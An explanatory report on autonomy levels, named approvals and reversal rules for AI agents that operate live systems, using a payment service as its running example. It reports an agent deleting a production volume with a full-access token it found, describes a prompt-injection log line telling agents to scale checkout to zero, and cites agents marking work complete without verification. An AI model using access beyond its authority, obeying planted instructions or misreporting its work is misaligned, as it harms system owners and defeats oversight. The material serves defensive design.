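# Autonomy levels, named approvals and reversals for AI agents that change live systems

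## AI agents that change live systems, and how changes are approved

An AI agent is an AI system that can use tools to run code, send messages or operate other software, whereas a plain chatbot only answers. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models, uses a similar definition, although the field has not agreed on one. Organisations now connect agents to live systems, which are systems in real use, where changes immediately affect people, money or records. An agent may restart a crashed program, edit a configuration, issue a refund or delete old data, often without anyone approving each step. An organisation that allows this has to decide how freely the agent may act, who is responsible for its actions, and who may undo them.

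### How an agent reaches a live system

Most current agents are built around a large language model, a program that produces text. The text changes nothing until a surrounding program acts on it. That program gives the model a list of tools. When the model outputs a request in the agreed format, such as to restart a service on a particular server, the program carries it out and returns the result to the model as new text. This repeats until the task ends or the agent stops to ask something.

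AI agents in IT operations mostly use the tools that human operators already had. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents in network and IT operations, lists monitoring systems, log stores, configuration repositories, the pipelines that build and deploy software, network controllers and ticketing systems. In its example of an on-call incident, a service slows down after a routine deployment. The agent looks up recent changes, runs a few queries on logs and measurements, and proposes a remedy, such as switching off the new feature or moving traffic elsewhere. Up to that point, the agent has only read data from the system. Any action that writes to it then has to pass policy checks and a trial on a small part of the traffic, with conditions that trigger a rollback. The survey also separates drafting a change from applying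 it, so an organisation can let an agent draft changes without letting it apply them.

A live system accepts a credential, such as a password, key or access token, as proof that a request is permitted. It checks the credential but not the reasoning that led to the request. An agent can therefore do anything its tokens allow, even if nobody meant it to have those tokens. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) describes an agent at the car-rental platform PocketOS that found a full-access token in an unrelated file and deleted a production volume in nine seconds.

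### An example: the payment service

For example, an agent that operates an online payment service, which web shops use to charge customers' cards, might have credentials for four kinds of action.

The agent can restart a service, such as the program that passes payments to the bank. If that program is stateless (it keeps nothing in memory that it will need later), a restart causes perhaps a few seconds of failed payments. The agent can also raise a rate limit, the cap on how many requests one shop may send per minute. A higher cap helps a shop handle a busy sale but also helps a thief test stolen card numbers. The agent can change firewall rules, which determine which machines may connect to which, and a wrong rule can cut off the bank or expose the customer database to the internet. Finally, it can delete a storage volume, a virtual disk that may hold nothing but old logs, or the only record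 of last week's transactions.

An AI-initiated change is a change to a live system that an agent proposes or carries out on its own initiative within a task. For example, suppose an engineer tells an agent that payments are slow and asks it to fix the problem. The agent reads the logs, traces the delay to one program and restarts it. The restart is AI-initiated because the engineer didn't ask for it. It would not be AI-initiated if the engineer had told the agent to restart that program.

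### Why approving every step becomes impractical

The obvious safeguard is to have a person approve each action in advance. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, works this way by default, but many users turn approval off. Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and that the share passed 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of its turns compared with 5% for beginners. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving actions in advance to watching the agent and intervening when needed, though it acknowledges that experienced users may simply take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

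Agents that other companies build on Claude show the same pattern. Humans were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls (single uses of a tool) on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic thinks one likely reason is that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Both percentages are upper bounds, because Claude classified the calls and sometimes found human involvement where there was none.

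If a repair to the payment service takes 300 tool calls and each approval takes twenty seconds, a person spends an hour and forty minutes only approving calls while the agent waits.

AI agents can manage longer tasks than they used to. METR, an evaluation organisation, tracks this in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page it updates as it tests new models. Each model gets a 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. The estimate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, which also notes that only five of the 228 tasks in the test suite are 16 hours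 or longer. METR warns that its current tasks cannot reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

A time horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent runs alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, and actual runs are far shorter than 16 hours. The median turn in Claude Code, from when the agent starts working to when it stops, lasted about 45 seconds. Even the 99.9th percentile only rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. METR's tasks are also self-contained software problems that involve no customers, so a long horizon is not evidence that an agent would run a payment service safely. If anything, agents' speed makes approval harder, because an agent that does two working days of expert work in a few hours sends requests to the approver far faster than a human colleague would.

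Few of those requests would need close attention. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the tool calls it sampled were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an approver reviewing 300 calls would have to spot the two or three that are irreversible. Nearly half the sample came from software engineering, so the share could well be higher for an agent that handles payments. Anthropic concludes that requiring approval for every action would add friction without necessarily adding safety. The company sells agents and has an interest in that conclusion, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on it.

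Watching an agent and interrupting it works only when the action is slower than the person watching. An engineer can halt a long reconfiguration halfway through, but a storage volume may be gone before the delete command has scrolled past. Some actions therefore need approval before they run, while many do not, and the practical problem is deciding which ones do.

### How organisations approved changes before agents

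IT departments had been sorting changes in this way for human staff, and three of their devices matter here.

Separation of duties is the principle that nobody should have enough privileges to misuse a system alone. *SoD*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example that the person who authorises a paycheck should not also be able to prepare one. An organisation can enforce the principle statically, by defining roles that no user can combine, or dynamically, by checking at the moment of access. The two-person rule, which requires two different people for an operation, is enforced dynamically. At the payment service, separation of duties would prevent the engineer who writes a new firewall rule from approving it.

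The change record is the written trail of each change. A control in NIST's catalogue of security controls, reproduced in CSF Tools' *CM-3*, requires an organisation to determine which types of change it controls, review each proposed change and approve or disapprove it, document the decision, and retain the record for a period it sets. The record is useful for more than audits. Responders to an incident need to know what changed just before the failure, and AWS's *Change Enablement in the Cloud* (2024), guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, recommends the record as one of the first things to consult.

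The third device, dividing changes into types, comes from ITIL, an internationally recognised framework for managing IT services. ITIL 4 defines a change as adding, modifying or removing anything that could directly or indirectly affect a service. It renamed change management "change enablement", and ITSM.tools' *ITIL (Version 5)* shows that the next version keeps the practice under that name. A change follows a fixed sequence, which Metro State University's *Change Enablement* sets out for its staff: someone records the request, assesses its risk and benefit, obtains approval, schedules the work to avoid conflicts with other changes, carries it out, checks the outcome and closes the record. The approval comes from a change authority, the person or group who can authorise that type of change.

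How much of this a change has to go through depends on its type. A standard change is routine, low-risk and pre-approved, which means the organisation assesses the procedure once rather than each time. AWS's *Change and release management* adds that a standard change has a defined trigger and consists of proven, documented actions. Restarting a stateless program at the payment service would qualify. The organisation assesses and authorises each normal change individually, with scrutiny in proportion to the risk. An advisory board may help assess the largest ones, but ITIL 4 encourages organisations to delegate many decisions to peer reviewers or automated tests. Raising a shop's rate limit would usually be a normal change. An emergency change has to happen as soon as possible, to end a major incident or close a critical security hole, so the organisation assesses it quickly and completes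 the documentation and full review afterwards.

The type of change depends on the circumstances as well as the action. Adding a firewall rule is usually a normal change, but it is an emergency change during an attack. Because this flexibility can be abused, Metro State University treats a high percentage of emergency changes as a sign of poor planning.

Pre-approved changes by machines are not new either. AWS describes deployment pipelines that an organisation certifies once and then lets deploy on demand, because the pipeline blocks any change that has not completed every required test and approval, and fills in the change record. As a rule of thumb, AWS adds that a resource that deploys automatically, with no human trigger, should not need a change ticket. In its example, a group of servers that grows with demand can add and remove servers without a ticket, but the group's settings and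 the image it uses to create new servers stay under change control.

That advice is sound for server groups because the settings determine in advance what the automation can do. Read literally, it would also exempt every AI-initiated change, even though an agent chooses its steps as it works, unlike a pipeline, which repeats its steps, or a standard change, whose known steps are pre-approved. An agent that restarted a program yesterday may conclude today that a full disk is the problem and delete a volume.

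Research has not closed the gap yet either. Bilal and colleagues surveyed 185 records to examine whether the safeguards around operational agents grow with the authority organisations grant them. They found comparatively strong evidence for agents that read data and diagnose faults, and much less complete evidence for agents that change configurations or run without a person in the loop.

### Capability, authority and autonomy

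An agent's capability, authority and autonomy are controlled by different means, though discussions of agents often conflate them. If the task is to delete a storage volume at the payment service, capability is whether the agent can find the right volume, confirm that nothing uses it and issue the correct command. Authority is whether the organisation permits the agent to delete volumes. Autonomy is how independently the agent may use that permission, for example whether an engineer has to approve each deletion first.

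Capability, authority and autonomy can each change independently. A better model raises capability but leaves permissions as they were. An administrator who removes the deletion right from the agent's token reduces its authority without changing its capability. Switching on automatic approval raises only autonomy, and this increases the damage a mistaken deletion can do. Published autonomy scales do not always separate the three; Bilal and colleagues, for example, define each level by the authority it grants. As PocketOS shows, a credential can also let an agent do things that nobody knowingly authorized, so somebody has to make sure that the agent's technical access matches its authority.

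The distinction also limits what we can conclude from good test results. Anthropic argues that its models could handle more autonomy than users currently give them. Even if that is right, a model's capability doesn't determine whether this agent should be allowed to delete volumes in this payment service, or who should have to agree.

### The three rules

Three rules carry the older controls over to agents that choose their own steps:

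1. An organisation sets the agent's autonomy level separately for each action class, a group of actions alike enough in effect and risk to share one rule.
2. Every approval is traceable to a named person who allowed that specific change, or to a written policy, with an identified owner, that allowed it in advance.
3. Nobody, human or agent, may undo a change on weaker authorisation than the change itself had.

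Autonomy levels range from only proposing changes to making them without prior approval. The payment agent, for example, might restart stateless programs without prior approval but only suggest deletions. An approval is a recorded decision, made before execution, that a particular change may go ahead. Authorisation is broader and includes the approvals, the authority behind them and their limits.

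An agent that reverses a change needs approval at least as strong as the original approval (the same-or-stronger rule), and the reversal may affect only what the original change affected (the no-wider-effect rule). Suppose the head of security approves a firewall rule one morning to block a range of addresses that fraudsters are using. That afternoon, a legitimate shop in the range complains, and the agent works out that removing the block would solve the shop's problem. The agent needs approval from the head of security or someone with at least equal authority, since otherwise a weaker permission could cancel a stronger decision. Restoring the whole firewall configuration from that morning's backup would break the no-wider-effect rule, because it would also remove every other rule that engineers had added since, and the head of security's consent to lifting one block does not cover those.

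## Levels of autonomy and what each one fixes

An organisation that sets an autonomy level for each action class must define each level precisely. A "semi-autonomous" restart could mean that the payment agent performs the restart and reports it afterwards, or that it waits until an engineer clicks a button. The definition of each level should state who starts the action, who decides whether it goes ahead, when a person can still intervene, and who answers for a failure.

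Suppose the program that sends payments to the bank hangs overnight. At the lowest level of autonomy, an engineer notices the fault, tells the agent to restart the program, and is responsible for the result. At a higher level, the agent notices the fault and asks for a restart, but the engineer decides. At a still higher level, the agent restarts the program and the engineer reads about it afterward. By then she can only repair any damage, and whoever allowed the agent to restart programs without approval is responsible.

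The four answers can vary separately. For example, an engineer may be able to interrupt an action that she never approved. Most published scales specify only some of the four, so the same level number can mean quite different things on different scales.

### Older scales, for undersea vehicles and cars

Scales of this kind are much older than AI agents. Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978) reviewed how people control remotely operated undersea vehicles and how that control changes with the degree of automation. Its ten-step scale runs from a human doing the whole job to a computer doing it and deciding whether to tell the human.

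The best-known scale today is for cars. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from an association of automotive engineers, has six levels, from no driving automation (Level 0) to full driving automation (Level 5). The level applies to the feature in use, so one car can operate at different levels depending on what the driver has switched on. It describes the role the design gives the driver, regardless of what the driver does. Someone who stops watching the road with adaptive cruise control on still has the role of driver and is neglecting it. Similarly, an engineer who clicks "approve" without reading the request is still the approver, so nobody can tell from the level alone whether she checked anything.

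*Automated driving*, an earlier summary of the SAE standard, calls the levels "descriptive rather than normative" and says their elements indicate minimum capabilities. When an organisation assigns a level to an agent, however, it grants a permission and sets a maximum.

### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. The paper treats autonomy as a deliberate choice, since the same model with the same tools can work at any of five levels. Each level is named after the user's role.

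At the payment service, an engineer acting as operator (level 1) plans the repair of slow payments herself and gives the agent particular jobs, such as summarising a log. The agent may suggest an action but must wait for her approval. As a collaborator (level 2), she divides the work with the agent, sees its progress in a shared view, and can edit its work or take over at any time. As a consultant (level 3), she leaves most of the planning and execution to the agent, which asks for her expertise and preferences. She can pause it and request changes, but she may not be able to take over directly.

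As an approver (level 4), the engineer hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a password or proposes a consequential action, and she can specify in advance which actions need her approval. The agent might ask a consultant what the new rate limit should achieve, but it would give an approver a finished figure to accept or reject. As an observer (level 5), she can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch.

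The scale is clear about who decides and when a person can intervene. It is less helpful about responsibility, partly because Feng and colleagues define a user as whoever makes the initial request, human or AI. An agent at the approver level could therefore get all its approvals from another agent, which would break the rule that every approval is traceable to a named person or a written policy. A human user may also be the wrong approver. If a shop asks the payment agent to raise the shop's own rate limit, the shop is the user, and separation of duties requires someone else to approve the change.

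The approver level also depends on the agent recognising consequential actions that the user did not list beforehand. Feng and colleagues leave open how to achieve this and how to stop bored users from approving everything.

### Autonomy certificates

The same essay proposes autonomy certificates, which are digital documents that state the maximum level at which an agent can operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. A third party, such as a government institute, a nonprofit or a company, would issue the certificate to the agent's developer. Other developers and agents could read it before working with the certified agent.

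To get a certificate, the developer submits a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", a structured argument, with evidence, that the agent behaves at a particular level and no higher. The certifier runs private tests and either issues the certificate or asks for a new version. A change to the agent's tools or environment can invalidate the certificate. If the payment agent gained a tool that edits the customer database, its developer would have to apply for renewal, though a minor update might get a quicker review.

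For the tests, Feng and colleagues suggest an "assisted evaluation", which sets an agent's level by how much help it needs to reach a chosen success rate. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone and counts as level 5 if it reaches that rate. Otherwise the evaluators repeat the tasks with a standby user who only approves or rejects actions, then with one who also gives advice, and so on until the agent passes. The least autonomous agents could need five rounds, so an evaluator may start from a guessed level and move up or down.

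The procedure is a sketch, and the essay reports no trial of it. The procedure also risks confusing autonomy with capability, which the essay argues are separate. A capable agent that stops to ask permission and a weak agent that gets lost both fail the first round, though the record of what the user did might distinguish them.

An agent certified at a low autonomy level would not always be low risk. Feng and colleagues conclude that an agent that can earn money after a simple approval poses similar risks to one that can earn it alone. An approval step at the payment service likewise adds little protection if the approver never refuses.

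### Permission set below capability

Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, object that the user-role scale has no procedure for assessing what an agent can do or how serious its mistakes would be. Their framework extends the existing reviews of AI projects at ExxonMobil, the oil company where they work. It gives each system an Autonomous Capability Level, from C1 to C5, for what it can technically do, and an Allowed Autonomy Level, from A1 to A5, for what the organisation permits it to do.

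At A1 ("hands on"), an agent performs a small task when a human calls it. At A2 ("instructions on"), it gives advice, and humans carry out every action. At A3 ("eyes on"), it carries out multi-step work under supervision, and each action needs human approval, a way to return to the previous step, or some other limit on the harm it can do. At A4 ("mind on"), humans set the goal and constraints but do not approve individual actions, even irreversible ones. At A5 ("mind off"), humans only set policies in advance, and the agent makes decisions within them.

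The order of the two lowest levels is awkward for live systems. An A1 agent can restart a server on command, while an A2 agent cannot act on the server at all. The scale ranks agents by how much judgement people hand over to them, not by how much damage they can do.

Zheng and colleagues are more explicit than Feng about who answers for failure. At A1, the person who called the agent corrects its errors. At A4, failures come mostly from badly specified goals and constraints, so attention shifts to the people who wrote them. At A5, the organisation that delegated the decision is accountable. An organisation should therefore never allow more autonomy than it is prepared to answer for. A system's capability limits its autonomy level, so a C3 system can get A3 at most. Reviewers then decide whether the risk justifies a lower level.

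ExxonMobil's data-pipeline system rates C4 as a whole because it breaks a goal into steps and coordinates them, although each specialised agent within it rates only C3. When someone asks the system to find and fix gaps in a data platform that collects live sensor readings from drilling, a supervising agent passes the work to the specialised agents. They locate the gap, read the job logs to find the cause and start a "backfill" job to supply the missing data.

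ExxonMobil nevertheless runs the system at A3, because an unchecked backfill job can corrupt other data pipelines, lower data quality without anyone noticing, or waste computing power. A human supervisor monitors the results, approves consequential actions and can step in. The company could have run the system at A2, with humans starting every job. Zheng and colleagues defend A3 partly by arguing that the repairs are reversible and that people can check the results against reliable data. That defence is weaker for the unnoticed errors they warn about, because other systems may have used the bad data by the time someone reverses the job.

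A second ExxonMobil system, which helps engineers interpret some 20,000 oil-field reports a year, rates C3 but runs at A2. Nobody can check its conclusions against an independent source, and a company cannot undo a wrong choice of equipment size once the equipment is down a well. The two cases show that the ratings are usable, but they cannot show that the chosen levels made either system safer, because they include no error rates or results from other levels. The paper leaves it to later work to measure how consistently different reviewers would assign the levels.

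### Autonomy, agency and what nobody can undo

Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to act intentionally, which in practice depends on an agent's tools. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has low agency, but it has high autonomy if it runs all day without supervision. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, define a separate scale for agency, based on what a system can perceive and affect.

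The agency levels describe something closer to technical access than to authority. At level 1, a model only reasons about the text it receives. At level 2, an agent has safe local tools, and at level 3 it can read external sources but not change them. At level 4, it can make external changes that are easy to undo, such as drafts. At level 5, it can make changes that are hard to undo, such as payments or final submissions.

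The division between levels 4 and 5 rests on Safin and Balta's argument that an action's reversibility depends on how the tool works and what a rollback takes in practice, not on who authorised the action. A storage volume is just as hard to recover after the head of engineering approves its deletion as after an agent deletes it unasked. An organisation therefore has to ask separately whether someone approved an action and whether anyone can undo it.

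Autonomy and agency still constrain each other. As autonomy rises, people have fewer chances to correct mistakes, so Safin and Balta argue that agency has to shrink to what the model can do reliably on its own. They think two combinations can work even under strict regulation: a powerful agent that acts only on command, and an independent monitor that can read but not write. An agent with high autonomy and high agency would be the most valuable and is currently the hardest to deploy.

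A developer can also change the action itself through "write staging", where the agent writes a draft that takes effect on the real record only when someone explicitly confirms it. The payment agent could disconnect an old volume and leave its data intact until an engineer confirms the deletion. Disconnecting the volume is easy to undo, so the agent might have more freedom to do that part.

In one of Safin and Balta's worked examples, a public-sector organisation uses agents to classify incoming documents and email each one to the responsible unit. When the classifier is confident, the system sends the email itself while humans observe. When confidence falls below a threshold, an expert has to approve, so the same system sends the same kind of email at two autonomy levels. Safin and Balta rate these emails as reversible because the recipients can catch a misdirected document. Anthropic, in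 its study of agent use, counted an email to a customer as irreversible. Both ratings are reasonable, which suggests that an action class should be defined by the recipient and the setting as well as the tool. The example has no published error rates, and Safin and Balta describe the relationship between autonomy and agency as qualitative.

### The scales compared

Two other scales are useful for comparison. *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI* (Reavis, 2026) presents a six-level draft scale from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that Reavis heads. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) surveys ways of evaluating agents and includes a four-level scale from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries.

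| Scale | What a level describes | Levels, lowest to highest | What the level applies to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | How an operator and a computer share control | Ten steps, from manual to automatic | A remotely controlled task |
| SAE | Which parts of driving the human and the system perform | 0 none, 1 assistance, 2 partial, 3 conditional, 4 high, 5 full | The driving feature in use |
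| Feng and colleagues | The user's role | Operator, collaborator, consultant, approver, observer | An agent in a given environment |
| Zheng and colleagues | The autonomy an organisation permits | A1 hands on, A2 instructions on, A3 eyes on, A4 mind on, A5 mind off | A whole application |
| Safin and Balta | The user's role and, separately, the system's reach | Operator to observer; text only to costly changes | A system or a single step |
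| Reavis | What humans approve or monitor | 0 advice only, 1 each action approved, 2 plan approved, 3 free within boundaries, 4 monitored, 5 self-directed | A system, perhaps each capability |
| OECD, in Lassiter and Bent | Whether a human has to agree or can object | Human support, in the loop, on the loop, out of the loop | A system |

The same level number can mean different things on different scales. At level 3 on Feng's scale, the agent consults its user, whereas at level 3 on Reavis's, it acts alone until it reaches a boundary, such as an expense above $1,000. Levels with the same name can also differ. Safin and Balta borrow the observer level from Feng, but their observer can intervene, while Feng's can only switch the agent off. A policy that refers to "level 5" without defining it could leave an on-call engineer unsure whether she can correct the agent or only stop it.

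### One agent that needs several levels

Suppose the payment agent may read logs freely, may restart services after notifying staff, and may never delete a storage volume. Reading logs fits Feng's observer level. Restarts fall between approver and observer, because the agent doesn't wait for approval but staff can do more than switch it off. The OECD's "on the loop", in which a system acts unless a human stops it, fits restarts better if the notice arrives early enough for someone to object. If the notice arrives at the same time as the restart, staff have a record of the restart but can't prevent it.

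The ban on deletion is a limit on the agent's authority, not an autonomy level. Even at Feng's operator level, an agent could delete a volume if its user told it to. The organisation has to enforce the ban through credentials.

Any single label for this agent would mislead someone. Its owners might call it an observer-level agent because it reads logs on its own, but that label doesn't rule out deletions. If they choose the operator level because deletion is dangerous, an engineer has to request or approve every log query. A3 comes closer, but it allows approval, reversibility or mitigation without specifying which applies to restarts.

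### One level per agent, or one per action class

There are still good reasons to want a single level. Zheng and colleagues point out that lawyers and risk managers join engineers in reviews, and that people apply an overly complex framework inconsistently or ignore it. A certificate is easiest to read if it states one maximum level. Reavis wants a shared vocabulary for boards, regulators and insurers. He ties the level to the seniority of the person who signs off, from a business owner at level 1 to an executive at level 4.

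A more serious argument is that actions can be riskier in combination than separately. ExxonMobil's reviewers rated the whole data-pipeline system higher than its parts because the parts could do more together. Restarting one payment server is harmless, but an agent that restarts all of them at once takes the service down, even if every restart complies with the rule. At PocketOS, the agent deleted a production volume using a token it found in a file. An organisation that assessed reading and deleting separately could miss that one made the other possible.

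The case for giving each type of action its own level is that the risks differ, and a single level would loosen or tighten the rules for every action at once. If the payment agent has handled restarts well for a year, its owners may want to stop approving them. With one level for the whole agent, they would have to loosen the rules for firewall changes too, or keep approving restarts unnecessarily. SAE solved the equivalent problem by attaching levels to driving features. Reavis recognises that a system might warrant level 3 for some actions and level 1 for others, but worries that separate levels would make the framework unwieldy.

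Some of the single-level schemes contain exceptions for particular actions. In Feng's scheme, the approver can list the actions that need approval, and the supervisor of ExxonMobil's A3 system approves consequential actions. Those exceptions determine what the agent does to a live system, so an organisation has to write them down whichever label it prefers. None of these proposals compares failures under one level with failures under several, so the choice between one level and several rests on this reasoning and on the precedent from cars.

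On balance, separate levels are the better choice for agents that change live systems. To address the problem of combinations, the agent as a whole also needs limits, such as a cap on restarts per hour, and credentials that block anything outside its authority. Reavis likewise argues that a policy confining an agent to development systems means little if the agent can still reach production. An organisation can also keep a single overall level to decide how senior the sign-off must be, as long as nobody uses it to decide whether a particular action may run.

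Separate levels require someone to sort actions into classes, which is easy to get wrong. A restart command that does little harm to a stateless program could lose transactions in a program that keeps them in memory.

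## Setting, raising and lowering the level for each kind of action

To set autonomy levels, an organisation lists what the agent can do, groups the actions into classes, rates each class, assigns it a level and enforces that level outside the model. The list should name operations on particular targets, not just tools, because the right class for a restart depends on which program is restarted. Sometimes even the tool and target don't determine the class, because a tool that sets how many copies of a program run can add a copy for a busy sale or switch the program off by setting the number to zero.

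### Grouping actions into classes

*The Security Autonomy Matrix*, a guide for corporate security teams, sorts agents' actions into five classes: reading data, writing, sending messages outside the team, spending money or other resources, and deleting. An action counts as deleting rather than writing if it makes even one change that the agent couldn't undo in the same system, with the authority it already has and without a saved copy.

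By this test, switching off a firewall rule at the payment service is a write, because the agent can switch it on again, while removing the rule is a deletion. Restarting a program is also a deletion, because it destroys whatever the program had in memory. This classification seems strict for a stateless program, but the guide allows one class to have different levels in different workflows. An agent could have wide freedom to restart stuck services whose memory holds nothing worth keeping, and still need approval to kill a suspicious program whose memory may be the only evidence of an attack.

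Having a backup doesn't change an action's class. If it did, a team could relabel any dangerous action by adding a backup, and the label would be wrong if the backup failed. A working backup can still justify a higher autonomy level because it limits the harm, so the organisation should record it separately as a safeguard.

Some commands do several things at once. If a command changes a rate limit and also emails the shop, the guide applies the lower of the two levels. For a script whose effects nobody can predict, a person should inspect and approve each run.

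### Rating the classes and assigning levels

The rating depends on impact, reversibility and environment. Impact is how much damage a wrong action could do. Under the guide, reversibility depends on whether someone can undo the action faster than the damage spreads. An engineer can remove a bad firewall rule in seconds, but by then a thief may already have copied the customer database. The environment is usually development (where engineers try things out), staging (a rehearsal copy of the live system) or production (the live system).

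AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* sorts actions into three tiers by impact and reversibility. Autonomous actions are low-risk and reversible, and the agent performs them without approval. Notify actions are medium-risk, and the agent performs them with operators aware. Approve actions are high-risk or irreversible, and the agent performs them only after explicit human approval. Either property is enough, so deleting a volume of worthless old logs needs approval because it can't be undone, even though a mistake would do little harm.

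Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, adds the environment. The paper proposes a design for agents that operate Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many machines. Its matrix covers four kinds of action in three environments:

- The agent may observe, for example by reading logs, automatically in all three environments.
- It may also propose changes automatically in all three, but in production a person reviews the proposal before it takes effect.
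- It may act, meaning change the system directly, automatically in development, with a notification in staging and with approval in production.
- Destructive actions, such as deletions, need approval in development and staging, and the agent may not perform them in production at all.

The last entry limits the agent's authority rather than its autonomy, since no approval can unlock it.

The two schemes differ on the payment agent's most common action, restarting a stateless program. AWS's tiers would probably let the agent do this alone, because it is low-risk and easy to recover from, but Podala Narasimha's matrix requires approval in production. Neither source reports failure rates that would settle the question. The stricter rule is a sensible starting point if the organisation has a way to relax it.

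### Why the agent should not declare its own tier

If an agent labeled each request with its tier, the agent would decide whether anyone checks its work. It could misjudge the risk, or an attacker could steer it through prompt injection, by hiding instructions in content that the agent reads. In one of Podala Narasimha's examples, an attacker writes a log line telling any agent that reads it to free up capacity by scaling the checkout program to zero. An agent that obeyed that line might also obey one telling it to label the request as routine. The design therefore assumes that the attacker controls the agent completely, and requires every safeguard to work even then.

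The agent's requests to its tools go through a program called a gateway, which computes each request's tier from the tool, its arguments and the target. In the checkout example, the gateway rejects the request to set the number of copies to zero, whatever reason the agent gives. The agent can't get around this by naming a false target, because the tools act on the same arguments that the gateway checked, so a request that names a development program changes only that program.

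Kubernetes then applies a second set of rules, called admission control, before it accepts a change. These rules still apply if someone steals a credential and bypasses the gateway. AWS also recommends writing its tiers as machine-readable rules and enforcing them at a gateway, rather than leaving them in a document.

It is easy to make mistakes when turning a table of levels into rules. Podala Narasimha's sample gateway policy allows restarts in production after approval but has no rule for restarts anywhere else. Because the policy rejects anything that no rule allows, it would block the development restarts that the matrix makes automatic. The paper presents its policies as illustrations, and this mistake only blocks an action that should be allowed, but the opposite mistake would let an agent act in production without approval. An organisation can catch both kinds of mistake by sending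 a test request for each of the matrix's twelve combinations whenever the rules change. The paper lists inconsistency between policies as a remaining risk and reports no measurements of how often attacks succeed against the design.

Some products can't hold one kind of action for approval while letting another run. If neither the software nor a manual check can enforce a level, *The Security Autonomy Matrix* advises lowering it to one the organisation can enforce.

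### Raising a level

Raising a level is itself a risky change, because it affects every later action in the class. AWS's *AGENTOPS06-BP03 Establish SME-driven validation and business approval workflows* sorts changes to the agent itself into three risk groups and puts an increase in autonomy in the highest, along with a change of model. Changes in that group need automated tests and then approval from several people, including a technical lead and a business owner. A minor change to the prompt's wording needs only the automated tests.

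Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, give a more exact rule. Their framework is for agents that learn a professional's way of working, and it sets a separate level for each skill. The levels run from observing only, through drafting and acting with approval, to acting independently under monitoring. The system groups the agent's outputs into windows of consecutive outputs and calculates a correction rate for each window, which is the share of outputs that a person had to correct. The agent moves up a level only if:

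1. the correction rate is lower than it was three windows earlier;
2. the rate is also below a fixed threshold;
3. enough outputs pass an automatic quality check, where a validated one exists;
4. a person authorises the promotion, and the system records it.

The system lowers the level automatically when the correction rate rises above a separate limit, or when the agent's work becomes too unlike what it has handled before. To regain the level, the agent has to meet all the conditions again and get a new human authorisation. Making promotion harder than demotion makes sense for the payment agent's restarts, because a mistaken promotion could take the service down, whereas engineers would only have to approve some extra restarts if the agent were demoted by mistake.

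Read literally, however, the formula's first condition blocks a perfect agent, because a correction rate of zero can't fall further. The correction rate also becomes less informative at the highest level, where people intervene only in exceptional cases and can't correct errors they don't notice. Even at lower levels, as Weber and Taneja acknowledge, a low rate may just mean that reviewers have stopped checking. An organisation that uses the rule for live systems therefore needs measurements that don't depend on reviewers, such as whether the restarted program is processing payments again.

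Weber and Taneja's pilot tested whether the system could detect and repair a drop in quality. It used 40 to 60 prompts per condition, with one language model scoring the text that another produced. No agent changed a live system or moved between levels, so the pilot did not test the promotion rule.

### What to count in a track record

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026), a review of evidence and practice, recommends raising autonomy one step at a time within one action class. For each class, the organisation records every proposed action, the level in force, the reviewer's decision, any changes the reviewer made, the outcome, and any later reversal or incident.

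The record has to include proposals that reviewers rejected or that timed out. Without them, it contains only actions that people approved, and the agent looks better than it is. Combining classes of action is just as misleading, because the overall approval rate may not change if the payment agent's restarts improve while its firewall changes get worse.

A high approval rate can hide serious errors. Suppose an engineer approves every rate-limit increase the agent proposes, but has to correct which shop it applies to each time. The approval rate is 100%, yet an agent acting alone would have raised the wrong shop's limit every time. Jarmak therefore also tracks the unmodified approval rate, the number of proposals approved without changes divided by the number reviewed. A rise in that rate does not justify promoting the agent if rollbacks are rising too.

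Each class of action also needs its own definition of success. A restart command can finish without an error even if the program never starts working, so a restart should count as a success in the record only when the program is healthy again.

The agent's own report is weak evidence of success. Khan and Kumar K S (2026), in *Soei*, analysed 45 real coding-agent sessions. Of 322 to-do items that agents marked complete after editing code, 186 (57.8%) had no test or other verification between the edit and the mark. The work may still have been correct, but the record contained no proof of it. The agents also requested 3,548 changes to files, of which 40 never succeeded. Anyone relying on a log that recorded only the start of each action would have counted those 40 as done. These figures come from programming and do not measure how often operations agents fail, but they are a good reason to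 judge outcomes by the live system's own monitoring.

### How much evidence is enough

Jarmak points out that nine unmodified approvals in ten and 90 in 100 both give a rate of 90%, although the smaller sample is much less precise. A confidence interval shows the difference. The Wilson interval, a standard choice for proportions, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed proportion, n is the number of observations, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For nine in ten, the interval runs from about 60% to 98%. For 90 in 100, it runs from about 83% to 94%. On the smaller record, the agent's proposals might need correcting almost never or two times in five.

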